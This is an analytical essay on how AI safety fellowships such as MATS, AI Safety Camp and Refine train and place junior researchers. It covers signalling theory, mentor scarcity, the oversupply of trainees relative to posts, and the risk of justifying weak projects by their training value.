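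A reader replied to the former student by defending doctorates as the easiest source of research funding for someone who doesn't already have any. That may still be true over several years, even though a fellowship pays more per week. But a secure stipend doesn't guarantee good training. Before accepting a place, an applicant could ask the group's third- and fourth-year students what they did last month and who chose that work. If most of them were repeating something they had mastered in their first year, she should expect the same.

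## Research output as a hiring credential

A paper can help someone get a job without making her a better researcher, though people often defend training projects by pointing to the jobs that follow. Nadia, the doctoral student who keeps making test models long after she has stopped learning from it, will still leave with her name on several papers, and employers may well hire her because of them.

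The economist Gary Becker, who developed the theory of human capital in the 1960s, treated training as an investment that makes people more productive later. On this account, employers value a paper for what the applicant learned by writing it. Michael Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, described another possibility, which is that employers can't see directly how good an applicant is, so they look for a signal, something visible that good applicants are more likely to have. A signal needn't make anyone more productive, but it has to be easier for able people to acquire than for others. Otherwise everyone would acquire it, or nobody would, and employers would learn nothing from it.

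Suppose a safety team has one research post, and applicants would spend up to six months trying to get it. Ana, an able researcher, can write a publishable paper in three months. Ben, a weaker one, would need nine. Neither would learn anything from writing it. If the team hires only people with a paper, Ana will write one and Ben won't. The team gets the better researcher and has no reason to change its rule, even though writing the paper didn't make Ana any better at research.

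### When a signal helps the field

Whether the field gains depends on what would have happened without the paper. Suppose whichever of Ana and Ben doesn't get the research post takes a support job, where either would add 0.5 research-years a year. Without papers to judge by, the team picks between them at random. The table shows their combined yearly output under three assumptions about what writing a paper does.

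| Effect of the paper | Output without papers | Output with Ana's paper | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It raises the writer's output in the research post from 0.6 to 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| It teaches nothing but reveals that Ana would achieve 1.2 in the post and Ben only 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| It teaches nothing, and both would achieve 1.2 in the post | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |

When the paper reveals a real difference between Ana and Ben, the field gains because Ana ends up where her ability matters most. If she would otherwise have spent the three months in the support job, the field lost 0.125 research-years while she wrote the paper, and better matching makes up for that in five months. When Ana and Ben are equally good, the paper only gets her a job he would have done just as well, and the field loses three months of her work.

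In all three cases, an observer sees a person with a paper achieving 1.2 and a person without one achieving 0.5. Spence (1981) used similar tables to make this point in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*. To tell the cases apart, the observer would have to know what people would have achieved with a different education or in a different job.

Perri's *Reconsidering Spence* (2014) worked out when better matching of people to jobs is worth the cost of the signal. In his model, able people are most useful in a skilled job and everyone else in an unskilled one. If able people are rare, employers who can't identify them put everybody in the unskilled job, so a signal does more good than it costs. If able people are somewhat more common, they still signal to get higher pay, but the total gain no longer covers the cost. If most people are able, employers simply hire everyone for the skilled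 job.

By this reasoning, a paper should help an unknown applicant more than it helps a MATS fellow, who has already passed a selection process that rejects about 94% of applicants. But in Perri's model, employers can create as many skilled jobs as they like. Where research jobs are scarce, fellows may keep using papers to compete for them, even if nearly all the fellows could do the work.

A signal can also reduce the time spent reviewing applicants. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Reading each for five minutes takes 56 hours. If a quick look at papers or references cuts the pile to 70, reading the rest takes about six hours, a saving of 50. Those 50 hours are worth 0.125 research-years if the reader's time is worth five times that of a competent researcher, as in the earlier illustration of a mentor's time. The quick look may also discard some of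 the best people.

### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. John Teichman conducted and analysed all the interviews. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, funders and government bodies.

Employers put most weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague whose standards they know. MATS reports that this gives them far richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Because so few people can supervise newcomers, employers feel they can't risk a bad hire. Papers and references don't help much with jobs adding safety measures to a company's products, because AI companies mostly fill those jobs with engineers they already employ.

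MATS calls its account a synthesis of impressions and doesn't count how many interviewees held each view. Few of them worked in governance. MATS also has an interest in the answer, since its fellowship is one of the main places where a newcomer can earn such a reference. Even so, the preference is easy to understand, because a mentor who worked with all four people on a paper knows who had the idea and who found the mistake in the code, which a reader can't tell from the list of names.

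Older figures also suggest that a paper isn't enough to get hired. In the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors told MATS that 77% of the fellows they evaluated could get a paper into a top conference within a year, but only 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team. Yet when that programme ended, over 60% of fellows considered their publication record an obstacle, according to MATS. Perhaps fellows overrated papers, or perhaps papers got people interviews but references decided who was hired.

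### Work trials and mentor evaluations

Some interviewees proposed four-week work trials solely to find out who works well in a particular organisation. They accepted that such trials would produce less research. MATS reports that an organisation could assess four to five times as many candidates this way. Cutting the length from twelve weeks to four explains only a threefold increase, so organisers would also have to take more people at once.

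Organisations also wanted longer trials, because three-month projects often don't show whether someone can do research independently or does well only under close supervision. The two requests are compatible, because an employer can see within days whether someone writes reliable code but needs much longer to see how they choose a question and what they do when it leads nowhere.

The proposal for short trials challenges the argument that a weak twelve-week project was justified because it got somebody hired. If the project mainly provided evidence of ability, a four-week trial could have provided much of that evidence. The other eight weeks need another justification, such as what the fellow learned or found.

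Interviewees also wanted every fellow to leave with a standard evaluation from her mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. They found ordinary academic references of little use, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A standard form would make fellows easier to compare, but it might be less informative than it seems.

MATS has mentors score fellows on four qualities. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, part of the unsigned working analysis of its admissions, finds that a single factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in these scores, depending on the cohort. The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences every score. Good fellows may also really be good at several things. Either way, an employer may learn little more from four scores than from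 one.

Mentors have a reason to write generous evaluations when those evaluations can decide whether a fellow gets a job. Employers could limit this by asking mentors to rank the fellow among the people they have supervised, because a mentor can't rank everyone first.

### What alumni credit

The alumni survey that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025 asked former fellows how the programme had helped them.

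| Benefit | Respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| Greater research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional contacts | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

Alumni named skill most often, although according to the summary published with these figures, contacts and a stronger résumé dominate the list and skill came up less often. Résumé, contacts and references together received 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill, which may be the basis for that claim. But some people named more than one benefit, so the 75 mentions could come from far fewer than 75 people. MATS also doesn't report how many of the 123 respondents answered this question, so the counts can't be turned into percentages.

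The survey suggests that alumni valued both what they had learned and what they could show for it, though the respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful. The survey can't establish which mattered more, because a former fellow knows whether a contact told her about a vacancy but can only guess how good a researcher she would have become elsewhere.

### How much a project's output reveals

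Reviewers score the research plans that MATS fellows write. If written work is a good guide to ability, fellows with higher-scoring plans should tend to impress their mentors and publish more afterwards. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares how fellows rank on these measures. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

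| MATS cohort | Correlation with mentor's rating | Fellows compared | Correlation with number of later publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.23 | 72 | 0.03 |
| 8.0 | 0.11 | 98 | −0.04 |
| 9.0 | 0.06 | 86 | 0.04 |

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.23 means that the fellow with the better plan also has the higher mentor rating in about 58% of pairs. At 0.06, it is about 52%, hardly better than a coin toss. According to the analysis, the correlation fell from cohort to cohort, but with fewer than 100 fellows in each, chance could easily explain this.

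These results count against using the plans to choose whom to hire, but they are weaker evidence about finished research. A plan describes what someone intends to do, and the newest scoring system also covers how far the project would reduce risk from AI, which a mentor's rating may not reflect. Publications also take time, and only 12 of the 87 fellows in the latest cohort had any when MATS made the comparison.

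Papers seem somewhat more informative. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that, in the two most recent cohorts with results, reviewers' scores for an applicant's past publications best predicted whether she would publish after the fellowship. The scores also helped predict mentors' ratings. But someone may publish repeatedly because she is good at research or because she is good at finding publishable questions, and the difference matters to an employer.

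Evidence from medicine is less encouraging. Brass and colleagues found that, for graduates of two of the medical programmes in their study, the number and impact of the papers written as doctoral students didn't predict whether those graduates later worked in the kind of research institution the programmes were preparing them for. Where people work also depends on what they want, so the papers may still have indicated ability.

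### Projects chosen for the paper

If employers hire people with papers, a fellow has a reason to choose whichever project is most likely to produce one. Suppose she can repeat a known experiment on a new model, with a 90% chance of a paper, or study one way a company's audit might miss sabotage, with a 30% chance. The audit project would be far more useful. But if she has a 50% chance of a job offer with a paper and 20% without, the replication gives her a 47% chance of an offer and the audit project 29%.

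An employer can remove much of this difference by trusting a mentor's account of how a fellow worked. The mentor can report that she designed a good test and abandoned it at the right time, even though it produced no results. So the preference MATS found for references should leave fellows freer to take risks, provided they know about it and their mentors don't need the papers themselves.

Like fellows, researchers at AI companies respond to what they can publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes an elaborate internal review of papers and says it shaped which projects researchers were willing to take on. The same article suggests that prestige in machine learning now depends less on conferences, because most people have already seen the important papers online. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Transformer that this weakens the incentive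 to publish at conferences. A fellow who wants attention may then prefer a surprising result to a sound one.

### When AI can write the paper

Spence's condition also explains how AI tools could destroy the signal. Suppose they cut the time needed for a publishable paper to half a month for Ana and one month for Ben. The job is still worth six months of work to each of them, so both now write one, and the team can't tell them apart. The team could require more papers, but Ben wouldn't give up until it required seven. Those would take Ana three and a half months, longer than her single paper used to, and someone would have to read all seven from each applicant who submitted them.

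Something like this may already be happening to written applications. MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection tool flagged at least one answer as AI-generated for 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). On the question with the broadest coverage, mentors later ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answer was flagged and 9.7% of those whose answer looked human-written. Reviewers may have marked flagged answers down, or weaker applicants may have relied on AI more. The tool also makes mistakes, especially with people who used AI only to correct their English.

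Peer review is a less reliable check on quality than it used to be. Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviewing, so often that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, publicly condemned the practice.

Employers can still use a paper to start a conversation. One recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own résumés. In a conversation about their papers, Ana could explain why she chose one comparison over another and which experiments she dropped, while Ben would struggle if a model had made those decisions for him. Work trials also reveal this difference, as long as the employer watches how candidates use AI and not just what they hand in.

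### Outsiders without the right referee

The more employers rely on references from people they know, the harder it is for people without those connections to enter the field. Interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety, and to seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. The professionals had spent an average of 15 years in fields such as law, government, healthcare and technology. Nine of them didn't know which signals mattered. Five of the seven people on the hiring side described screening questions, such as which events a candidate had attended, that tested familiarity with the community more than professional competence.

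One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another was told to demonstrate initiative by building something, but nobody could say what would count. Most of these professionals came forward after an earlier article on the subject, so people with bad experiences are probably over-represented. But three organisations admitted they struggled to interpret credentials from outside the field, which suggests the problem is real.

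Employers understandably prefer people they know. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for his research team, Dovetail, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger from scratch. Someone who has hired in regulated finance replied to the interviewers that other industries accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving posts empty. That is a fair challenge to any organisation that wants to act quickly, but a small safety team may have only one manager, so it can't pass a weak recruit to another as a bank usually can.

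Fellowships could solve the problem by giving outsiders a mentor who can vouch for them, but they also seem easier to get into for people who already have contacts. In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. The referees may not have caused the difference, since people who know someone in the field have often worked in it already.

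It is less clear that these people do better once admitted. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, in one cohort, mentors gave the 32 fellows with such a referee an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. Among the 59 fellows with enough data, knowing whether they had such a referee did not improve predictions based on reviewers' scores. This analysis considered only where the referee worked, and a mentor may learn much more from a detailed reference by someone she trusts.

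As with training, an organisation that tries out an unknown candidate bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with other employers, so there will probably be too few trials unless a funder pays for them. One interviewee suggested learning from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship, which gave graduates of any subject the same test. Those who passed could spend two paid years at any federal agency that took them. This was easier to arrange because the agencies all belonged to one government, whereas AI safety organisations would first have to agree on what to test.

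## Mentor time and the value of one more junior researcher

A funder who pays to train one more researcher needs to know the researcher's marginal value, which is what the field gains from adding her, given how many people it already has and how many it can supervise. This can be far below the average value of researchers in the field. The first person to study how a model might sabotage its developers' work may establish the subject, while the fortieth may spend much of her time waiting for a senior colleague to read her draft.

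A fellowship adds a whole researcher to the field only if the fellow would not have joined otherwise and the field has room for her. It adds only a little if she would have joined anyway, or if she displaces an equally good candidate who then leaves, as Tomas might have after losing the audit post to Lena.

The field has room for a newcomer when there is a salary, useful work and somebody to supervise that work. Whichever of these runs out first limits how many newcomers the field can absorb.

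### Which people are scarce

For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek collected all the documents she could find in late April 2026 from roughly the previous three years on hiring and training in the field. She also drew on five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff and on conversations with people in various jobs. She concludes that the field has a good supply of young researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. Research managers seem particularly hard to find, although they don't have to be great researchers themselves.

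A shortage of supervisors can explain why employers complain that they can't find people while capable applicants complain that they can't find jobs. An employer with nobody free to supervise a newcomer will hire only someone who hardly needs supervision, as MATS's interviewees also suggested. Training another ordinary junior researcher doesn't help that employer much.

Żurek found shortages outside research too. Organisations struggle to hire experienced heads of operations, and without one they may be unable to take on more researchers. One grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety. Few programmes train people to protect AI systems from theft and attack, yet nearly half the AI company jobs listed on one careers organisation's job board required such skills.

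Żurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and still leave places unfilled, which is harder to reconcile with a surplus of juniors. Either very few applicants are good enough, or the programmes are turning away people who would do well. She worries about the second possibility, because reviewers have little time for each application and even the best selection methods predict performance only moderately well.

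She acknowledges gaps in her evidence. She had been around AI safety for four months, and much of her material came from grantmakers at Coefficient Giving and from MATS, so several documents that agree may all rely on the same few people. She found almost nothing public about what policy organisations need, and no reliable count of how many people worked in the field in 2026. Her belief that leaders are scarce rests mostly on anecdotes, and she found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. The evidence that mentors are scarce is stronger, but it comes mainly from what employers and programmes report about themselves.

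### Training researchers when the field needs managers

Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, counted about seven fellowships for people who don't want to do research. They take around 300 fellows a year, or roughly one for every seven or eight research fellows in 2026. Kairos reports that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research vacancies may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the basic requirements. Kairos had a reason to stress the shortage, because it was advertising a new non-research programme at the time. But it had also spoken to about 30 senior leaders, and its account is consistent with Żurek's.

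Chris Clay, who assembled the alumni profiles, thinks the imbalance sustains itself because newcomers see research fellowships as the way into the field, and employers then treat a fellowship as proof of commitment, even for jobs that involve no research. Clay suggests that someone who is better at research than 94% of people, and so just misses a fellowship, might be better than 99% at advocacy or government work, and that nobody in the field would ever find out.

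A person with long experience of hiring disagreed with part of this. If a former researcher and a business-school graduate both wanted to manage a technical team, they would choose the researcher, because researchers can learn to manage people but managers can't learn enough about the technical work to set priorities. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed, and described teaching mathematics to non-technical staff at one organisation, all of whom dropped out. One failed class proves little, and the argument doesn't apply to jobs in finance or events, but it seems right for research management.

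If so, an ordinary research project could be good preparation for managing research, even when there are too many candidates for junior research posts. This would require the fellow to take a job managing research afterwards, and Kairos thinks fellows rarely leave research. A mentor could make that move more likely by putting the fellow in charge of part of a project that other people carry out. MATS (2026) added a track for founders and field-builders that autumn and moved to three cohorts a year.

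### How MATS allocates mentors

Experienced researchers are surprisingly willing to mentor. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors at MATS and asked for about 223 fellows in total, but the programme expected to admit 80. The following summer, 115 people applied to be mentors.

MATS asked 12 advisers from research organisations, AI companies, think tanks and funders to rate these applicants out of ten and recommend how many fellows each should have. It generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, then chose some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from past fellows and its own research managers. It ended up with 38 mentors and 77 fellows, and the median fellow shared a mentor with two others. It fell short of 80 fellows because some mentors took fewer than they were offered, and it couldn't quite make up the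 difference from its waiting list.

So MATS had plenty of volunteers, but some of the people it most wanted had no more time to give. The cutoffs also depended on how many places MATS had, so some of the applicants it turned away may have been good mentors. The number of fellows per mentor gives no sign that the shortage is getting worse. In summer 2023, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), 15 mentors took 60 fellows, or four each. The average had fallen to two by winter 2024–25, and MATS planned for 100 mentors and 120 fellows in summer 2026, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. Some of those 100 mentors share a stream, however, so the 2026 ratio overstates how much attention each fellow gets.

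Ryan Kidd calls mentors, not fellows, the main client of MATS. Mentors volunteer their time, and he considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows. If a fellow declines a place, MATS can usually find another good fellow, but a leading researcher who stops volunteering is hard to replace. MATS therefore handles the funding, housing, office space and logistics, and mentors get research assistance and practice at supervising in return for their time.

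This arrangement keeps good mentors, but it can work against training. A mentor who wants help with a paper has reason to pick the applicant who can already do the work, and that applicant may have the least to learn.

### A mentor's week

Ines, an invented mentor, works 40 hours a week. An hour of her research is worth five hours of a competent researcher's time, as in the earlier illustration. She can take three fellows, who would each work full-time on their projects, as MATS normally requires. Without her, each would spend the week on something worth 8 hours of a competent researcher's time.

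Suppose a fellow's week is worth 30 hours of the mentor's time when she gives the fellow one hour of attention that week, counting both the findings and the later benefit of the training. The week is worth 42 hours if she gives two, 56 if she gives four, and 65 if she gives seven. Nobody has measured these values, but they reflect the likely pattern that the first hour prevents the worst mistakes and later hours help less.

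| Ines's weekly hours with each fellow | Her own research | The three fellows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and they go elsewhere | 200 | 24 | 224 |
| 1 | 185 | 90 | 275 |
| 2 | 170 | 126 | 296 |
| 4 | 140 | 168 | 308 |
| 7 | 95 | 195 | 290 |

Ines does the most good by giving each fellow four hours a week. Beyond that, an extra hour adds only three hours' worth of work to a fellow's week and displaces five hours' worth of her own research. The 80 hours per project in the earlier illustration is about seven hours a week, so a mentor like her could do more good by supervising less.

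If the fellows' values are only half as high, perhaps because most of them would have succeeded anyway, two hours each becomes the best choice. Having fellows is then only 9 hours a week better than having none. Like Nadia's supervisor, Ines may see little of the later benefit herself.

By the same figures, one more fellow can be worth less than the average fellow. Suppose Ines mentors for a fixed 12 hours a week. Three fellows get four hours each and produce 168 hours' worth in total. Six fellows get two hours each and produce 252. The average is then 42 per fellow, but the three extra fellows add only 28 each, because they take some of Ines's time from the first three. Subtracting the 8 each would have produced elsewhere leaves 20. If fellows need three or four hours of mentoring a week to learn much, taking six instead of three could even lower the total.

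A research manager can change this calculation. Suppose a manager whose time is worth as much as a competent researcher's could take on two of the four hours Ines spends on each fellow, without any loss of quality. Ines would get back six hours a week, worth 30 of a competent researcher's hours, in exchange for six of the manager's. The net gain is 24 hours' worth of research a week, which is why Żurek thinks some aspiring researchers would achieve more as research managers than by doing research themselves.

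### When a training system outgrows its posts

Supervision isn't the only limit, because trained people also need somewhere to work. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, borrowed a measure from the study of epidemics. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people whom one patient infects. In their version it is the number of doctoral students whom one professor graduates over a career:

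R₀ = (doctorates per year ÷ number of professors) × length of career in years

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had about 1,000 professors and awarded about 500 doctorates a year, or ten per professor over a 20-year career. Larson and colleagues calculated 7.8 for American engineering as a whole. If the number of posts stays constant, only one of those 7.8 graduates can replace the professor, so about 13% can get an academic post.

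*Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024) repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021 and got an average of 8.1. The share who could expect a post fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014, then levelled off between 11% and 12%. *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences* (Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues, 2015) estimated that biomedicine had one post for every 6.3 graduates.

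The results for single disciplines are less reliable. Environmental engineering had an average R₀ of 17.3, the highest of any discipline, but the figure fell to 6.3 when Roy and colleagues combined it with civil engineering, because universities classify the two differently.

A bigger objection is that many graduates don't want to be professors. Neuroskeptic, in *Does Science Produce Too Many PhD Graduates?*, points out that the sustainable R₀ must therefore be above 1, perhaps far above, and that Larson and colleagues don't estimate how many people opt out. If half of graduates want an academic post, a professor can train two over a career without creating a surplus, and at an R₀ of 7.8 about a quarter of those who want a post can get one.

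Growth also makes room. In a year, retirement frees about one post in *T*, where *T* is the length of a career, and growth adds a fraction *r*. The share of graduates who can get a post is then roughly

(1 + *rT*) ÷ R₀

If careers last 20 years and each mentor trains 7.8 graduates over that time (an R₀ of 7.8), increasing the number of posts by 5% a year doubles the share of graduates who can get one to about 26%. Employing every graduate would require growth of 34% a year.

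Alignment and its training programmes have both grown quickly. Suppose the field has 3,000 researchers and a tenth of them leave each year, freeing 300 posts. If 1,500 different people finish fellowships that year and want research jobs, the other 1,200 need new posts, so the field has to grow by 40%. It might manage that for a year or two. If the number of fellows kept pace with the field, the field and its supply of supervisors would both have to keep doubling about every two years.

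People in the field have worried for some time about producing more aspiring researchers than there are jobs or further training for. Kidd (2023) lists this risk in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* and accepts that it is a real concern.

Fellowships can at least adjust their intake more quickly than doctorates can. *The Hog Cycle of Law Professors* examines German legal scholars, who take about eight years to qualify for a professorship. When universities expanded in the 1970s, and again after reunification, many people began training at once. In the data, when many scholars qualified in one year, fewer tended to qualify eight years later. A fellowship that tracks its alumni can shrink its next cohort within months if they can't find work, provided its funding doesn't depend on growth.

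### Trainees who make room for others

Some alignment trainees increase the number of people the field can absorb, most simply by becoming mentors, whereas the engineers in Larson's model compete for a fixed number of posts. A fellow who receives four hours of mentoring a week for twelve weeks uses 48 hours of a mentor's time. Once she can supervise equally well, she can provide that many hours to others in a single programme. Marius Hobbhahn was a fellow in early 2023 and by winter 2024–25 was one of the advisers choosing mentors for MATS. But he had also founded Apollo Research by then, so most fellows will probably take longer.

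Others create jobs by founding organisations. Żurek cites a MATS figure that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have done so. If the ten founders among 100 alumni started four organisations that each employed ten people, they would create 40 jobs. The field would gain from these jobs only if the money for them would otherwise have gone unspent or been spent less well. Żurek believes that well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, so new organisations often compete for the same grants. She also guesses that perhaps only a few of those founded each year have much impact.

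One or two exceptional people can justify a whole cohort, but they are a weaker reason to enlarge it. If an ordinary extra fellow leaves the field 0.05 research-years worse off after counting everybody's time, and an exceptional one adds 10, another place is worth offering when the chance of finding such a person is better than about one in 200. Even that small chance may be too much to expect, because the extra place goes to someone near the bottom of the list, where the ML4Good organiser thought exceptional people were rare. If the organiser is right, a programme's average results overstate the case for expanding it in the hope of rare successes.

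### Whether the field lacks people or places

Hiring records could settle much of this. The table gives the pattern that each kind of shortage should produce in junior research posts.

| Record | Too few good candidates | Too few funded posts | Too few supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of vacancies | Long | Short | Long for posts that need supervision, and longer still for senior ones |
| Failed searches | Common, because no finalist was good enough | Rare | Common, because the finalists needed too much help |
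| What the employer would have done with the runner-up | Rejected her anyway | Hired her with more money | Hired her with another manager |
| What the runner-up did next | Soon found another safety job | Left, or took another fellowship | Left, or took another fellowship |

The number of applicants per vacancy is much less informative, since hundreds of people can apply without any being suitable. Long vacancies can also mislead if the employer is slow or pays too little. Researchers would therefore need records from many organisations, separated by type of job and seniority, and the reasons for each failed search. They should also ask fellowships with unfilled places what the best rejected applicants lacked.

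The question about the runner-up is the easiest of these to ask and probably the most useful to a funder. If most employers say they would have hired her but had no one free to supervise her, funding a research manager would help junior researchers more than funding another fellowship place.

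## When training value hides a weak project

When mentors are scarce, a weak project does harm even if it costs little money, because it uses mentoring hours that a better project needed. It can also be hard to criticise. If someone objects that the project found nothing, its supporters can reply that its purpose was training and that the participants learned a great deal. This may be true, but nearly every project teaches its participants something, so supporters can give the same reply whether or not the project was a good choice.

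### AI Safety Camp and Refine

In early 2024 AI Safety Camp appealed for funding, and its organisers said they couldn't run a tenth edition without it. The ninth had 130 participants on 26 projects. One critic looked up the papers the camp listed as coming from its projects. Only two dated from 2022 or later, one in a journal the critic considered second-tier and the other at a conference workshop. The most recent finished camp had 52 participants. An organiser replied that papers were the wrong measure, since "most of the value comes from the upskilling".

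AI Safety Camp's organisers present it largely as a way for newcomers to learn by doing, so they can cite its training value without the evasion of promising findings and switching to training when none appeared. But they claim both kinds of value. In a 2025 appeal, the camp described itself as "part incubator and part talent funnel", and said its alumni had founded 10 organisations and taken 43 jobs in AI safety. A programme can serve two purposes well, but its supporters can also answer a complaint about one by pointing to the other.

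The organiser agreed that someone could reasonably count the research alumni had done since the camp, and that a lack of very successful alumni would be a major strike against it. She was less sure how much the successful ones had needed the camp. She also volunteered that one participant regretted joining because they could have learned more doing other things. A former participant who had donated to the camp argued that the number of papers hardly reflects how good the programme is, a claim that is harder to test. It could well be right, since the camp had listed only eight papers since 2018, but then its supporters need to name a better measure of quality.

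One grantmaker assessed the camp by looking at the project leaders and the directions they proposed. The grantmaker liked only a few of them, thought the leaders were markedly worse than in earlier years, and recommended against funding. This is a sensible way to assess even a training programme, because newcomers learn what a good problem looks like partly from their project leader. It is less useful for predicting how much they will learn about running experiments.

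Adam Shimi was much harsher about his own programme. In 2022 he ran Refine at Conjecture, an AI safety company, to create researchers with radically different agendas from the established ones. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, he scores the result as none out of five. He also reports that the participants became more productive, met many alignment researchers and published about 25 posts, and that he himself got "a crash course in management". All five participants said the programme had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi still wrote that the pilot had failed by its original measure, when he could have led with these gains and called it a success.

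One commenter thought this too harsh, since even a perfectly run programme would rarely produce a wholly new direction. That objection to the target is fair, but outsiders could raise it only because Shimi had stated a target and reported results against it.

### How the defence can mislead

Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, imagines Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver declares that the opera is best for that too. Lewis argues that two measures can be related without the same option ranking first on both. If the value of projects' findings were unrelated to their training value, the project with the best findings out of 20 would have a one-in-twenty chance of also being the best for training. A moderate correlation would raise that chance but still leave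 it low.

A mentor who picks a project for its findings, then calls it excellent training when it fails to produce them, has, like Oliver, changed his reason and kept his conclusion. Lewis notes that a biased person may still be right, so suspicion alone doesn't show that the mentor is wrong. But if he had chosen the project for training, he would have compared several projects by what they teach, and it is easy to ask him whether he did.

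People can also count one gain several times. *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018), written by the founder of a charity, describes how five organisations that were each necessary for an achievement can together claim 500% of it if each takes full credit. Different fellowships can each claim full credit for the same alumnus, as with the founders of Apollo Research, and the same problem can arise within a single project. Suppose a project's findings are worth 0.05 research-years and its training is worth 0.175, half the value in the original illustration. The trainee, the mentor and the funder each compare the whole benefit of 0.225 research-years with only what they put in themselves.

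| | Cost | Benefit counted | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 0.05 | 0.225 | +0.175 |
| Mentor | 0.20 | 0.225 | +0.025 |
| Funder | 0.05 | 0.225 | +0.175 |
| All three together | 0.30 | 0.225 | −0.075 |

Each can truthfully say the project wouldn't have happened without them, and each sees a gain, but together they have lost about four weeks of a competent researcher's work. Counting the benefit once and subtracting all the costs from it avoids this mistake. If the mentor also became a better supervisor, as Shimi did, that is a separate gain and should be counted too.

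Programmes often take credit for training people without asking whether they would have got the same training elsewhere. *USEQIP* (2026), a report on a Canadian summer school in quantum information for undergraduates, describes a survey of 198 alumni. Of the 36 who replied, 25 said the school had influenced their path a great deal. But a summer in an ordinary laboratory might have influenced them just as much. Refine's organiser asked participants a better question, whether the programme had been more useful than their alternative, but five people's answers to their own organiser can't settle it.

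Shimi also worries that creating new researchers can be a way of leaving the hard questions to the next generation. Training value comes entirely from later work, so at some point somebody has to choose a project for its results. If Lena goes on to mentor fellows whose projects are also worth doing only for the training, and those fellows do the same, nobody in the chain has yet made an AI system safer.

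### Choosing between two projects

Training can account for most of a project's value and still be a poor reason to choose it over other projects. In the illustrative formula, the original project's training is worth 0.35 research-years and its findings only 0.05. But if every other project on offer would teach about as much, the choice should depend on the value of their findings.

The trainee's chance of staying and the five-year horizon multiply together to 3.5, so the difference in net value between two projects with the same costs is

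difference = (difference in D) + 3.5 × (difference in g)

The table keeps the mentor's time and the trainee's alternative at their starting values.

| Project | D | g | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.15 |
| Better findings, slightly less training | 0.15 | 0.09 | +0.215 |
| Better findings, but the mentor makes every decision | 0.15 | 0.04 | +0.04 |
| The original topic with a superb mentor | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.325 |

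Compared with the original, the second project gains 0.10 from its findings and loses 0.035 from its training. It would still be the better choice if it taught over a quarter less than the original, as long as its g stayed above about 0.071.

This argument assumes that projects differ less in what they teach than in what they find. That is probably true for execution and writing, since nearly any experimental project gives a trainee code to debug, weekly meetings with a mentor and a result to explain to strangers. It is much less true for judgment, because some projects leave the trainee far more decisions than others, and the surveys of Japanese scientists suggest that this matters later. A project like the one in the third row, where the mentor has chosen the question and the method, may produce good findings but teach little. The comparison is therefore most reliable between projects that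 leave the trainee a similar share of the decisions.

It also fails when an exceptional mentor will supervise only one topic. In the fourth row, the fellow should take the less useful topic because working with that mentor teaches her 50% more. If the mentor's time is also more valuable, valued at 0.30 instead of 0.20, the net value falls to +0.225, barely ahead of the second project. Before accepting this exception, a funder should ask whether the mentor could supervise another topic. A similar exception applies when the more useful project needs skills the fellow doesn't have, since she might spend twelve weeks watching other people do the work.

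Findings can decide the choice between projects only if someone can predict them. A D of 0.05 might mean a 5% chance of a result worth a full research-year, and a D of 0.15 a 15% chance. Few mentors can reliably tell those apart, judging by how poorly the scores for MATS research plans predicted publications. If the mentor can't tell them apart and gives both projects about a 10% chance, the original comes to +0.20 and its rival to +0.165, so the small difference in training decides after all. But nobody can predict g to within 0.01 either, and when the totals are that close, the fellow might as well do whichever project interests her more.

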